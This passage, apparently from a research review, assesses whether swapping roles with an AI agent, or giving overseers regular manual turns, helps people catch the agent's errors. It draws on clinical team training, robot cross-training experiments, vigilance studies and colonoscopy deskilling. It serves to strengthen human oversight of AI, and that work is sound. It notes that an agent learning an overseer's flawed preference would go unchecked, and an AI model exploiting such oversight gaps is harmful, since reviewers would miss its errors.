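The conclusion doesn't follow from those two tests. Each test compares one group's gain with zero, but a claim about swapping requires testing whether the two gains differ from each other. The swapped group gained 3.3 points and the control group 1.7, a difference of 1.6. Suppose each gain had a standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) of 1.2 points, an invented figure. In groups of this size, a gain has to be a little over twice its standard error to be significant. The swapped group's gain is 2.75 times its standard error, so it is significant, while the control group's is 1.4 times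 and is not. But the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points. The 1.6-point difference is less than one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

The swapped group also started 1.3 points lower, which left it more room to rise, and the groups finished only 0.3 points apart. Knowledge scores rose by about 14 percentage points in both groups. The experiment therefore gives very little reason to think that swapping had an effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

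Hedges and colleagues observed that the pharmacists needed the physicians' help to place the tube, and that the physicians checked with the pharmacists about which laboratory values to use. Each group had to explain a familiar job to beginners, so some of the benefit of a swap may come from teaching. An engineer could ask the agent to coach her while she writes a change, but then she would have no independent version to compare with the agent's.

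*Use of profession-role exchange* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tested the difference between students who swapped roles and those who didn't. Sixty medical, pharmacy and nursing students in Wuhan, China, visited people with diabetes at home to teach them how to manage the disease. Half the students did the work of another profession during the visits. Scores for understanding professional roles rose by 18 to 21 per cent among students who swapped and by 9 to 12 per cent among those who didn't, and the difference was significant for all three professions. Students who swapped also moved further towards the view that doctors should not dominate decisions.

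This is the best evidence in the medical studies that swapping roles adds something beyond working side by side. However, the evidence is about attitudes, which the students reported immediately after the visits. The students knew which group they were in and could probably guess which answers the organisers hoped for. Wang and colleagues describe the group assignment as random in their methods but as not random in their limitations, so the groups may have differed from the start.

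Training can also bring people's mental models closer together without any swap. Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, studied 29 hospital trauma teams with 186 members. All the teams spent six hours on simulated emergencies in their own trauma rooms, some using a set of checklists and the others following the standard treatment sequence without them. The study did not test job swapping. The researchers asked team members who was responsible for each task and who should tell whom about it, then measured how far their answers agreed. Average agreement rose from 71.4 to 78.3 per cent with the checklists and from 71.7 to 77.1 per cent without them, and the two gains did not differ significantly.

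The trauma study had no untrained group, so answering the same questionnaire twice could explain part of the rise. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and an overseer needs accuracy more. Still, the study shows why a rise in shared understanding after a swap isn't enough to credit the swap.

### Whether anyone caught more errors

None of these studies measured whether staff caught more of one another's mistakes. The 2021 abstract reports the number of errors the team made. A nurse who has the right catheter ready prevents an error, while one who notices that the surgeon has picked up the wrong catheter catches an error. An overseer's main job is catching errors, because the agent has usually finished its work by the time she sees it.

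Skov and colleagues, who run the Copenhagen programme, write that nurses became more willing to speak up and began to discuss treatment options with the surgeons. They argue that more people in the room can now spot a near miss. These are their impressions, and they don't report how often nurses spoke up or were right to.

Even if the impression is correct, only part of it would carry over to AI. Before the course, many nurses felt inadequate and passive beside the surgeon. Training that gives a nurse the confidence to challenge a senior colleague solves a problem of rank, which an engineer doesn't have with an agent. She may have a milder version, though, if she hasn't written code for a year and the agent's explanation sounds more expert than hers would.

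Measuring this would require a simulated operation in which the experimenter plants a known mistake, called a seeded error. For example, the surgeon might ask for a stent of the wrong size. The experimenter would count how many nurses objected when the size was wrong and when it was right, because a nurse who queries everything isn't catching errors in any useful sense.

### What swapping cost the staff

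Swapping roles gives skilled people work they can't do well, often in front of colleagues. This can damage psychological safety, the belief that you can ask a question or make a mistake without being embarrassed or punished. Some of the Copenhagen nurses disliked the first test, in which the instructor watched in silence while they attempted an operation nobody had taught them. One felt judged on something she had no basis for knowing. They were much happier once the instructor began coaching them as they worked.

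Some nurses also felt they had no choice about attending. The researchers invited them in person and by email, participation was voluntary, and nobody declined, but one nurse said it hadn't felt optional. An invitation from one's own department can feel like an instruction, so the full turnout doesn't show that everyone wanted to come. The online material was in English and full of doctors' classifications, and at least one nurse wondered whether the course was a sensible use of time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Skov and colleagues add that nurses feared the surgeons had asked for the training because they were dissatisfied with the nurses. That worry eased when the organisers explained the purpose.

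Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Authentic roles matter*, interviewed 16 nurses and doctors from a Danish intensive care unit about simulation training. Staff felt safer when they kept their own roles, and most preferred to train that way. Junior staff were the most negative about swapping. Some feared being given a role above their competence, and some said they learned nothing from it. Very experienced clinicians tended to be more positive. One participant said that playing another role had improved their understanding of how to communicate in their usual one.

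The junior staff who felt unsafe were describing courses away from their own unit, where the room and the team may also have been unfamiliar, so the swapped role may not be the only reason. The first author was a senior doctor in the unit and led its simulation programme, which could have affected what junior colleagues said in an interview. But the organisers of the Copenhagen programme reported similar complaints about it.

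*Acute stress in residents playing different roles during emergency simulations*, a preliminary study, compared residents who played the physician with residents who played the nurse. Their average heart rates were 101.5 and 91 beats a minute, respectively, and their anxiety scores were 44 and 42. Neither difference was significant, so there was no sign that the nurse's role was more stressful. However, a small study could miss a real difference, and heart rate doesn't measure whether someone feels free to ask a question that might seem stupid.

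Krarup and colleagues also saw people play their borrowed roles for laughs, and they worry that caricature gives a false picture of the work. In Monza, every participant mocked the other profession. Nurses playing the surgeon complained extravagantly about blocked suction, as real surgeons apparently do. De Laurentis and colleagues thought the mockery might have released some tension. That seems reasonable when people joke while still doing the task, in this case removing a model tumour, but caricature does more harm if it replaces the task.

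The cost may be modest. Skov and colleagues estimated that three days of training, with one instructor for two nurses, cost a tenth as much as an aortic stent graft, or about as much as ten hours of intensive care. They also found it easier to organise than whole-team simulation, because they could train one profession at a time. That advantage would be larger with an AI agent, because only the humans' schedules would need arranging.

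### Who should swap, and how far

People who have to anticipate or check a colleague's work have the most reason to try doing it. The Copenhagen nurses learned the surgeon's job although no surgeon learned theirs, so a swap can be useful even if it goes only one way. A company can therefore have its engineers write some changes before deciding whether the agent should also review them. There is less evidence about what senior staff gain from doing the junior job. The surgeons in Monza passed instruments, but de Laurentis and colleagues gave the before-and-after teamwork form only to the nurses. The endoscopists did report more confidence with nursing tasks.

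New staff should probably learn their own job first. One Copenhagen nurse said the course would have made no sense before she had worked in the operating room, and the Danish interviews also suggest this order. But another Copenhagen nurse wanted the training to be compulsory for newcomers, and Skov and colleagues report that novices gained confidence faster with it. A few weeks of ordinary reviewing before the first swap would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested the timing.

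No study compared a short swap with a long one. The swaps ranged from half an hour in the endoscopy pilot to several sessions in Copenhagen, and the evidence that people learned the job is stronger for the longer programme. Its nurses repeated each case four times and did not have to reach a surgeon's standard in the simulator. This suggests having the twelve engineers work on three or four similar old bugs, with a colleague available to help and no requirement to match the agent's speed.

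Swapping suits these engineers because they can already write code. A product manager who approves the agent's changes but can't program would be more like the pharmacist with the breathing tube. The Danish staff preferred to swap into roles less advanced than their own. It would be better for the manager to start by watching an engineer do the task, or by writing only the test cases, than to spend a day trying and failing to do it.

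The complaints from Copenhagen are mostly avoidable. The company should tell engineers why it wants them to write changes by hand, let them refuse without explaining, and keep the results out of their appraisals. If it needs a score from before the training, it should say that the score is only a baseline. Engineers should do the agent's task in their own way, since imitating the agent would only teach them what they already believe about it.

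## How a robot and a person were trained by swapping jobs

In the flight simulators and hospitals, both partners in a swap were people. Nikolaidis and Shah replaced one of them with an industrial robot and wrote a learning algorithm so that the robot would also learn from each swap. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a two-way swap between a person and a machine, although neither was overseeing the other.

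The task was to fix three screws. The person placed each screw in one of three positions, and the robot drilled it. Even in this simple task, people preferred different orders. Some wanted to place all the screws before the robot drilled any, while others wanted the robot to drill each screw before they placed the next. No single order was correct, so the robot's goal was to follow its partner's preference.

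### What the robot learned in each phase

The robot's program described the job as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a task that unfolds in steps. It has four parts:

- The states are the possible layouts of the workbench. Three positions that can each be empty, filled or drilled make 27 layouts.
- The actions are what the robot can do, such as drill a particular screw or wait.
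- The transition probabilities, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), give the chance that the layout will change from *s* to *s′* when the robot takes action *a*. What happens next depends on the person's move, so this table is the robot's picture of the person.
- The rewards, *R*(*s*, *a*), give the value of taking action *a* in layout *s*.

A policy assigns one action to every layout, and the robot's policy is its own role in the task. The program computes the policy that earns the most reward over the whole job, counting each later step at 90 per cent of the one before. Training then goes as follows:

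1. The designers fill in starting values for the rewards and the transition probabilities, and the program computes a first policy.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its policy. The program records what the person does and updates the transition probabilities.
3. In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places. The robot picks its moves at random, using the probabilities in its table, so it does a rough imitation of the person. Whenever the person takes action *a* in layout *s*, the program adds a fixed amount *r* to *R*(*s*, *a*).
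4. The program computes a new policy from the updated tables, and the cycle repeats.

The robot therefore learns what the person is likely to do in the forward phase, and what the person wants it to do in the rotation phase. A coding agent trained this way would learn to predict an engineer's verdicts from her reviews, and how she wants changes written from the changes she writes herself. The person can learn too, which Nikolaidis and Shah consider a key feature of the method.

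A small example shows how the robot becomes more certain about what the person will do. Suppose the workbench is empty and the person can start at position A, B or C. The designers don't know which she prefers, so they enter one imaginary sighting of each, which gives each move a probability of one third. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which here is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

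She then starts at A three times in a row. The counts become 4, 1, 1 and the probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy is (2/3 × 0.585) + 2 × (1/6 × 2.585), or about 1.25 bits. The robot now expects her to start at A, but still gives her a one-in-three chance of starting somewhere else. If she starts at B the fourth time, the counts become 4, 2, 1 and the entropy rises to 1.38 bits.

If the designers had set the starting counts to ten imaginary sightings of each move, the same three starts at A would have reduced the entropy only to 1.57 bits. Large starting counts suit a designer who already knows how people do the job, but they make the robot slow to learn that a particular person does it differently.

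To get one figure for the whole task, Nikolaidis and Shah average the entropies of the different layouts, weighting each layout by how often it occurs. They call this the entropy rate:

*H* = −Σₛ *μ*(*s*) Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s′*) log *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s′*)

Here *μ*(*s*) is the weight of layout *s* and *π*(*s*) is the robot's action in it.

The reward update is cruder. Suppose that when a screw is in place, waiting starts with a reward of 5 and drilling with 0. Ignoring any effect on later steps, drilling becomes the better choice after the person drills at that point once if *r* is 10, or three times if *r* is 2. A large *r* helps the robot learn quickly, but it also means that a single careless demonstration can change its behaviour.

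### The experiment with 36 people

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and asked each how they would like to do the job. They then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference, so that every human-robot pair had something to learn.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two kinds of training, both with a virtual version of the robot. One group swapped jobs with it. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. A widely used learning method called Sarsa(λ) turned the ratings into rewards. Afterwards, all participants went through the possible layouts and chose what they would do and what they wanted the robot to do. Finally, they did the job with the real robot.

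| Measure | Swapped jobs | Gave ratings | *p* | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 0.96 | 0.75 | < 0.01 | 36 |
| Time with both in motion (seconds) | 5.44 | 3.18 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Time the person spent waiting (seconds) | 7.19 | 10.17 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Time the robot spent waiting (seconds) | 4.61 | 9.22 | 0.04 | 20 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | < 0.01 | 36 |
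| The robot did its job as I preferred in the real task (out of 5) | 4.74 | 3.12 | < 0.01 | 36 |

The times for shared motion and human waiting come from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot, Abbie, drilled the previous one. It was reasonable to compare only these people, because someone who wants all the screws in place before any drilling will wait a different amount of time however well the robot behaves. An analyst who didn't know which group each person was in measured the times.

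Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty about its partner also fell further in the group that swapped (*p* = 0.04).

Nikolaidis and Shah describe the difference in human waiting time as a 41 per cent decrease, and MIT News repeated the figure. But the decrease from 10.17 to 7.19 seconds is only 29 per cent. The people who gave ratings waited 41 per cent longer than those who swapped jobs, which is probably where the number comes from. The 71 per cent increase in shared motion is correct.

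The timing results are also less secure than the others. Besides the three times in the table, the researchers compared how far people kept from the moving robot, and some of those who had given ratings stood back from it (*p* = 0.03). A strict correction for testing four measures would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and none of the four results is that low. That correction is too strict for measures that overlap this much, and all four favour swapping. Still, 20 people is a small group, and I would put more weight on the match between plans.

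The experiment measured how smoothly the pairs worked together but not how good the work was. The researchers left out completion time because it depended mostly on the person's preferred order, and they did not count mistakes. The results are therefore relevant to mutual prediction and trust, but not to catching errors.

### Other explanations for the result

The two groups gave the robot different kinds of information. Suppose two screws are in place and the robot waits when the person wanted it to drill the left one. The robot can learn from a rating of "bad" that it shouldn't have waited, but not which screw to drill. If the person takes over the drill instead, the robot immediately sees that it should drill the left one. Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge that their rotation phase resembles learning from demonstration, an established training method in which a person shows the robot what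 to do. Their comparison may mainly show that robots learn faster from demonstrations than from ratings.

The learning methods differed as well. After each round, the cross-training program recomputed the robot's whole policy from its tables. Sarsa(λ) adjusts its estimates bit by bit as rewards arrive, which is a handicap when training lasts only three rounds. The researchers gave it a fair chance by tuning its settings for this task and making each reward the same size as in cross-training. But because the experiment changed both the information and the learning method, it can't show which one mattered.

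The match between plans has a similar problem. It compares the robot's policy with the person's preference, so it can rise from 0.75 to 0.96 because the robot learned, even if the person learned nothing. A test of prediction would need to ask participants which drilling action they expected, but they only chose the one they wanted.

Even the robot's lower uncertainty may be partly a by-product of better drilling. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, a follow-up on the same 36 people, that the entropy calculation counts only the layouts on the person's preferred path. Suppose she wants the robot to drill each screw immediately, but the robot hasn't learned this and keeps waiting. The layout with screw A drilled and screw B in place then never occurs, so the robot can't observe what she does there and its uncertainty can't fall. She would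 look unpredictable because the robot learned slowly, even if she was perfectly consistent.

One participant in the ratings group placed the screws in the same order in every round, but the robot learned to drill only the first one promptly and then waited for the rest. The entropy fell less steeply than for a person whose robot had learned the whole preference.

Shah has suggested that the person's learning explains the better teamwork. She told MIT News that people who switch roles can adapt to the robot's capabilities and learn what it is likely to do, whereas ratings pass information only one way. Some participants waited because they didn't know what the robot would do next, which fits her account. But others waited because the robot had not learned their preference, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the person's learning from those of the robot's.

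A better comparison would train some robots on demonstrations from a different person with the same preference. Those robots would learn as much as the others, but their partners would never have done the drilling. If these pairs worked as smoothly as the pairs that swapped, the benefit would come from the robot's learning alone. The twelve engineers' company could then show the agent some well-written old changes and get the same benefit without taking anyone away from reviewing.

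Practice time may also have differed. Swapping took slightly longer than rating, but participants interrupted the training so often to talk to the experimenters that the researchers could not measure its length reliably. The extra time was probably too short to explain the whole difference in results, but it should still count as a drawback of the method.

The trust scores are the easiest result to explain without a special effect of swapping. After training with ratings, about a quarter of the robot's planned actions went against what its partner wanted, so people had good reason to trust it less. Higher trust is also not the same as trust that matches the robot's reliability. Kerstin Dautenhahn, then a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire, gave MIT News another reason not to be surprised: people readily treat robots as social partners. Taking turns with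 a robot might make it seem more like a colleague, whether or not it drills any better.

### People who changed their minds

A robot that learns one person's habits has a problem when those habits change. The original analysis had set aside eight people for changing their preference, while the follow-up looked at six who switched strategies or behaved inconsistently. One of the six switched on purpose to see how the system would respond. Another trained the robot to expect the screws in the order C-B-A, then placed them in the order A-B-C with the real robot without realising it. The robot's uncertainty about her rose sharply.

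Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a robot could use such a jump as a warning and slow down or keep further from the person. They note that six people are too few for a statistical test. The idea could also apply to code review, where an agent that had learned an engineer's habits might flag an approval that was out of character for her. The agent couldn't tell whether she had made a mistake or found a better way to review, so someone would still have to check.

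The robot's policy was less robust than its warning signal. Nikolaidis found in his master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (2014), that the learned policies were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) describes a test of this. Most of the real participants had placed the screws as they had in training, so the researchers simulated people who deviated increasingly from their demonstrations. Cross-training did about as well as a newer method when the simulated people did not deviate, but it fell behind as the deviations grew.

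A possible reason is that the person adds reward only in layouts she visits during the rotation phase. In a layout she never demonstrated, the robot can rely only on the designers' starting values. Similarly, an engineer who swaps with an agent on three invoice bugs will have shown it very little about how she would want a database migration done.

### Learning a bad preference

A more serious weakness of cross-training for oversight is that the robot learns whatever the person prefers, even when something else would work better. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested this in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* with 69 people who worked online with a simulated robot. Each pair had to carry a table out of a room. They were more likely to succeed if the robot faced the door, because its sensor could then see the exit. The researchers made the other direction look quicker and kept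 only people who initially preferred it.

The study compared three robots: one that always insisted on the better direction, one that cross-trained with the person, and one that estimated how willing the person was to adapt and insisted or gave way accordingly.

The third robot estimates the chance that the person will switch to its strategy. It considers five possible values for this chance: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At first it treats them as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. Suppose the person has seen the robot's strategy but sticks to her own. The robot multiplies the probability of each value by the chance of a refusal under that value, which is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average estimate falls to 0.25. A second refusal would lower it to about 0.17. When the estimate is low enough, the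 robot adopts her strategy. The full model also allows for a few random moves.

With the adapting robot, 13 of 23 people (57 per cent) ended up using the better direction, compared with 6 of the 23 who cross-trained (26 per cent; *p* = 0.036). People rated the adapting robot as no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. The robot that always insisted on the better direction got everyone to use it, because the table wouldn't move otherwise, but people found it less trustworthy than the adapting robot (*p* = 0.048).

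The comparison favored the adapting robot, because the researchers told it which direction was better, while the cross-trained robot had to learn what to value from a person who was wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that swapping roles had improved the flow of work with a physical robot, which an online task with buttons couldn't test. They propose combining the two methods.

I think the result matters more for AI oversight than the screw experiment does. Suppose one of the twelve engineers always sets her tests at noon. An agent that adds reward to whatever she does would learn to write noon tests too. She would like its work and probably trust it more, and neither of them would catch the midnight bug. If an agent learns from swaps, the company needs a check on what it learns that doesn't come from the same engineer, such as a second reviewer or a record of which changes later failed.

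### Disruption instead of swapping

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) argue in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* that cross-training doesn't scale well, although Shah had worked on the original swap. The screw task had only 27 states, and learning a partner's job becomes impractical when the jobs are very different or the team is large. They instead adapted perturbation training, which lets each member keep their own job and had done well in the drone experiment by Gorman and colleagues.

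Their task was to put out fires in five houses. At each step, the person and the robot had ten seconds to agree on which fires to fight, and they took turns to open the discussion. Wind made the fires spread, and dry conditions made houses burn down sooner. Thirty-six people each worked with a simulated robot in one of three conditions:

| Training | What the pair practised | How the robot stored what it learned |
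|---|---|---|
| Perturbation with AdaPT | Calm conditions, then wind, then dryness | A separate set of values for each condition |
| Perturbation with Q-learning | Calm conditions, then wind, then dryness | One set of values, overwritten as it went |
| Procedural with Q-learning | Calm conditions every time | One set of values |

Q-learning is a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. AdaPT, the researchers' own method, keeps a library of what the robot learned in each condition and uses it when the robot meets a new condition. Every pair did six practice rounds, and the robot trained on its own between rounds. The pairs then faced calm conditions with different starting fires, and two new combinations of wind and dryness.

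The AdaPT pairs did significantly better than the procedural pairs on one of the new mixtures (*p* = 0.0045) and better, but not significantly, on the other. In calm conditions, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the varied practice did not detectably harm performance on the routine task. This is more encouraging than the naval experiment, in which cross-trained teams did worse at their ordinary work.

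However, these two groups differed in both their practice and the robot's learning method. To isolate the effect of varied practice, the researchers would need to compare the two groups whose robots used Q-learning, and they did not report that test. The study also had no group that swapped jobs, so it can't show whether disruption works better than swapping for a person and a robot.

The comparison between the two perturbation groups is cleaner, because the people in them had the same practice. The AdaPT pairs did significantly better on two of the three tests (*p* = 0.0037 and *p* = 0.0491). Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that a person can't make up for a robot that learns badly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one game and about a dozen people per group, but it suggests that when an engineer swaps roles with an agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next, the engineer's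 own practice may not be enough to make the pair work well together.

Twelve more people trained on a screen with AdaPT and then did the tests beside a physical robot. They scored slightly higher on average than those who did the tests on a screen, though the difference was not significant. In the screw experiment, people also trained in a virtual environment before working with the real robot. Both studies make it more plausible that engineers could practise on a copy of the code and apply what they learned to live work.

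### Repeats and newer experiments

Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the screw experiment. *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012) had earlier reported similar results from a virtual environment alone. The robot's model of the teamwork converged better after swapping than after ratings (*p* = 0.02), and people felt more strongly that it followed their preferences (*p* = 0.01). *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) is the journal version of the work and should not count as a second experiment. It makes the same comparison and discusses using the robot's uncertainty to detect human errors.

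Newer work on learning partners has tended to leave out role swapping. *NestRL* (2026) trains an agent to adapt to people who are adapting to it, while each partner keeps its own role. Twenty-five people worked with this agent and with the strongest existing alternative. The NestRL agent's delivery rate in a recipe-based task improved from one episode to the next as it adjusted to its partner.

In their tests between pairs of agents, those that had trained together did well with their original partners but much worse with partners from other training runs, even when both had settled on the same recipe. They seem to have developed private conventions. If an agent spent months swapping with one engineer, it might work very well with her but badly with the other eleven, so a company should rotate the people who take part.

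*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 21 club players each played a game of chess with an AI partner of intermediate strength. On every turn, one partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the human player decided who did which. The players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. The AI didn't learn from the switches, and nobody intended them as training.

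Players made worse moves after a switch. The expected loss from a move, estimated with a strong chess program, was about 29 per cent higher on turns when the player had switched (*p* = 0.005). This excludes the first move of each game and positions that were already decided. Switching may not have caused the difference, because people may switch when they are already in trouble. By one measure, positions before a switch did not differ significantly in how critical they were, which counts somewhat against that explanation. But the players' eyes wandered more over the board before a switch, which suggests they were finding the decision harder.

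Some players switched roles to test their partner. One let the AI choose the piece on a turn with an obvious answer, to see whether it would notice that a piece was under attack. Others drew large conclusions from little evidence. One traced a lasting change of approach to a single early move that lost a knight, and another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose.

An engineer who swaps with an agent could easily do the same after one bad change, so it makes sense for her to look at several before deciding how far to trust it. The chess result is also a reason to swap for a whole bug at a time, because if she takes over halfway through the invoice change, she has to work out what the agent was trying to do as well as how to fix the date.

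## Giving the overseer regular turns at the AI's task

Hardly any researchers who tested role swaps counted how many of a partner's mistakes people caught afterward. A few flight simulation experiments from the early 1990s came close. Participants monitored an automated system, did its task by hand for ten minutes, and then went back to monitoring, and the experimenters counted the failures they caught before and after. This is only the human half of a role swap, but it is the most direct evidence that doing the machine's task helps an overseer find errors.

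### Ten minutes back at the controls

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while automation detected engine faults. The automation missed some faults, which people had to catch. There were three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, everyone in one group took over fault detection for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been catching too few faults took it over. A control group left it to the automation and kept monitoring.

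The first report of the experiment appeared in a US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. The experiment tested 18 people who were not pilots, in three groups of about six. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught about 35 per cent of the faults that the automation missed. After the manual turn, the two groups that had been offered it caught about 62 per cent. In an earlier experiment, people who did the engine job by hand throughout had caught about 75 per cent, so the turn seems to have made up roughly two-thirds of the difference between watching and working by hand.

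Experienced pilots showed the same pattern, but less severely. Eight of them caught about 70 per cent of faults when working by hand and about 55 per cent when backing up the automation. Pilots who then had a manual turn also did better than pilots who didn't. The improvement faded over about the next half-hour, but in a further experiment a second manual turn, 20 minutes after the first ended, restored it.

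These are large effects, but the groups were tiny. The control group also had no interruptions, so a ten-minute coffee break, or a reminder that the automation misses things, might have done some of the same good. Watching an engine gauge is also quite different from reviewing code changes. The participants were waiting for a rare signal while their hands were busy with something else, whereas an engineer with a queue has something new to read every four minutes. Her attention may decline more slowly, or she may keep reading but take in less.

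In 2021, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during a similar 90-minute simulation, with automation at four levels of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Some participants only watched the automated task, while others also had planned sessions of doing it by hand. Those who only watched looked at the task less and less if the automation was always right, and more and more if it was always wrong. Both trends were much weaker among participants who had manual sessions.

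Planned turns at the task kept people looking at automation they might otherwise have ignored, but also weakened their sensible reaction to automation that was always wrong. People who only watched looked at the automation less as their trust grew. That trust could be a cause or a result of looking less, because someone who stops looking also stops seeing failures.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which control of a task passes back and forth between person and machine. People handled failures and critical events somewhat better with it, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.55), which would put the average person ahead of about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The figure is only loosely relevant to role swapping, because many of these systems gave work to the machine when the person was overloaded,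 whereas a practice turn gives work to the person.

Johnson also found that switching worked least well when it was triggered by a drop in the person's performance, partly because people felt they were being corrected. But in the 1993 report, the performance trigger worked about as well as a fixed schedule. A company loses little by choosing a fixed schedule, which also keeps the turn from looking like a punishment.

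### Renewed attention or retained skill

Taking a turn at the AI's task might help the overseer by restoring her attention or by preserving a skill she would otherwise lose. These effects call for different schedules, because attention can lapse in twenty minutes and recover in ten, while skill probably fades over months and takes longer to rebuild.

The simulator results seem to reflect a loss of attention rather than skill. Detection fell within about 20 minutes of watching, which is too soon for people to have forgotten how to read a gauge. The benefit of taking a turn at the task also wore off quickly, which would be odd if people had relearned something.

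The most discussed evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system, and Zhou (2025) summarises the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

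The objections are serious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of procedures had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the earlier and later patients differed, and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group had more men, who have more adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection.

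van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to flag growths may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall instead. That becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails, so they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of work with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and couldn't settle the question.

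After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did about 47 per cent of their procedures without it. That was far more unaided practice than any company would give its engineers, yet the doctors' unaided detection fell. Either something other than AI caused the fall, or regular turns at unaided work are not enough by themselves to prevent it. If AI was the cause, it seems more likely that the doctors got used to waiting for its marker than that they lost the ability. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less far across the screen when they had AI help.

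The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

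| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That again sounds more like a change in attention or habit than a loss of skill. But the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because a modest loss would fit both. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

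Other results are more reassuring. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline in their long-term study, but they urge caution because it was observational. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. Sánchez's October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal from one study that could be confounded, though the nine main studies he appraised don't include the Norwegian trial.

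None of this covers someone who hardly does the task for two years, and many engineers are heading toward that situation. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which followed professional software engineers over time, found that 82 per cent reported spending less time writing code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) share the World Economic Forum's worry that overseers lose competence, and they ask employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work.

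Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted a good manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. They also cite evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The equivalent for an engineer would be losing the ability to track down a fault before losing the ability to type a loop.

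Small but direct experiments support using short turns to renew attention, while the evidence for using longer turns to maintain skill is plausible but indirect. A programme can include both without too much burden, provided it doesn't rely on ten-minute turns for the practice that a whole afternoon would give.

### Choosing the cases and the timing

Past cases are the better default for long turns. The company already knows how the midnight bug ended, including the refund failure that appeared three weeks later, so it can tell the engineer what she missed. Gan and Gan accept simulation and designed exercises as substitutes for routine production, provided someone checks that people learn from them. The one clear advantage of live cases is that the company can use the result. They suit short turns, where the engineer does one useful piece of a change she was about to review anyway.

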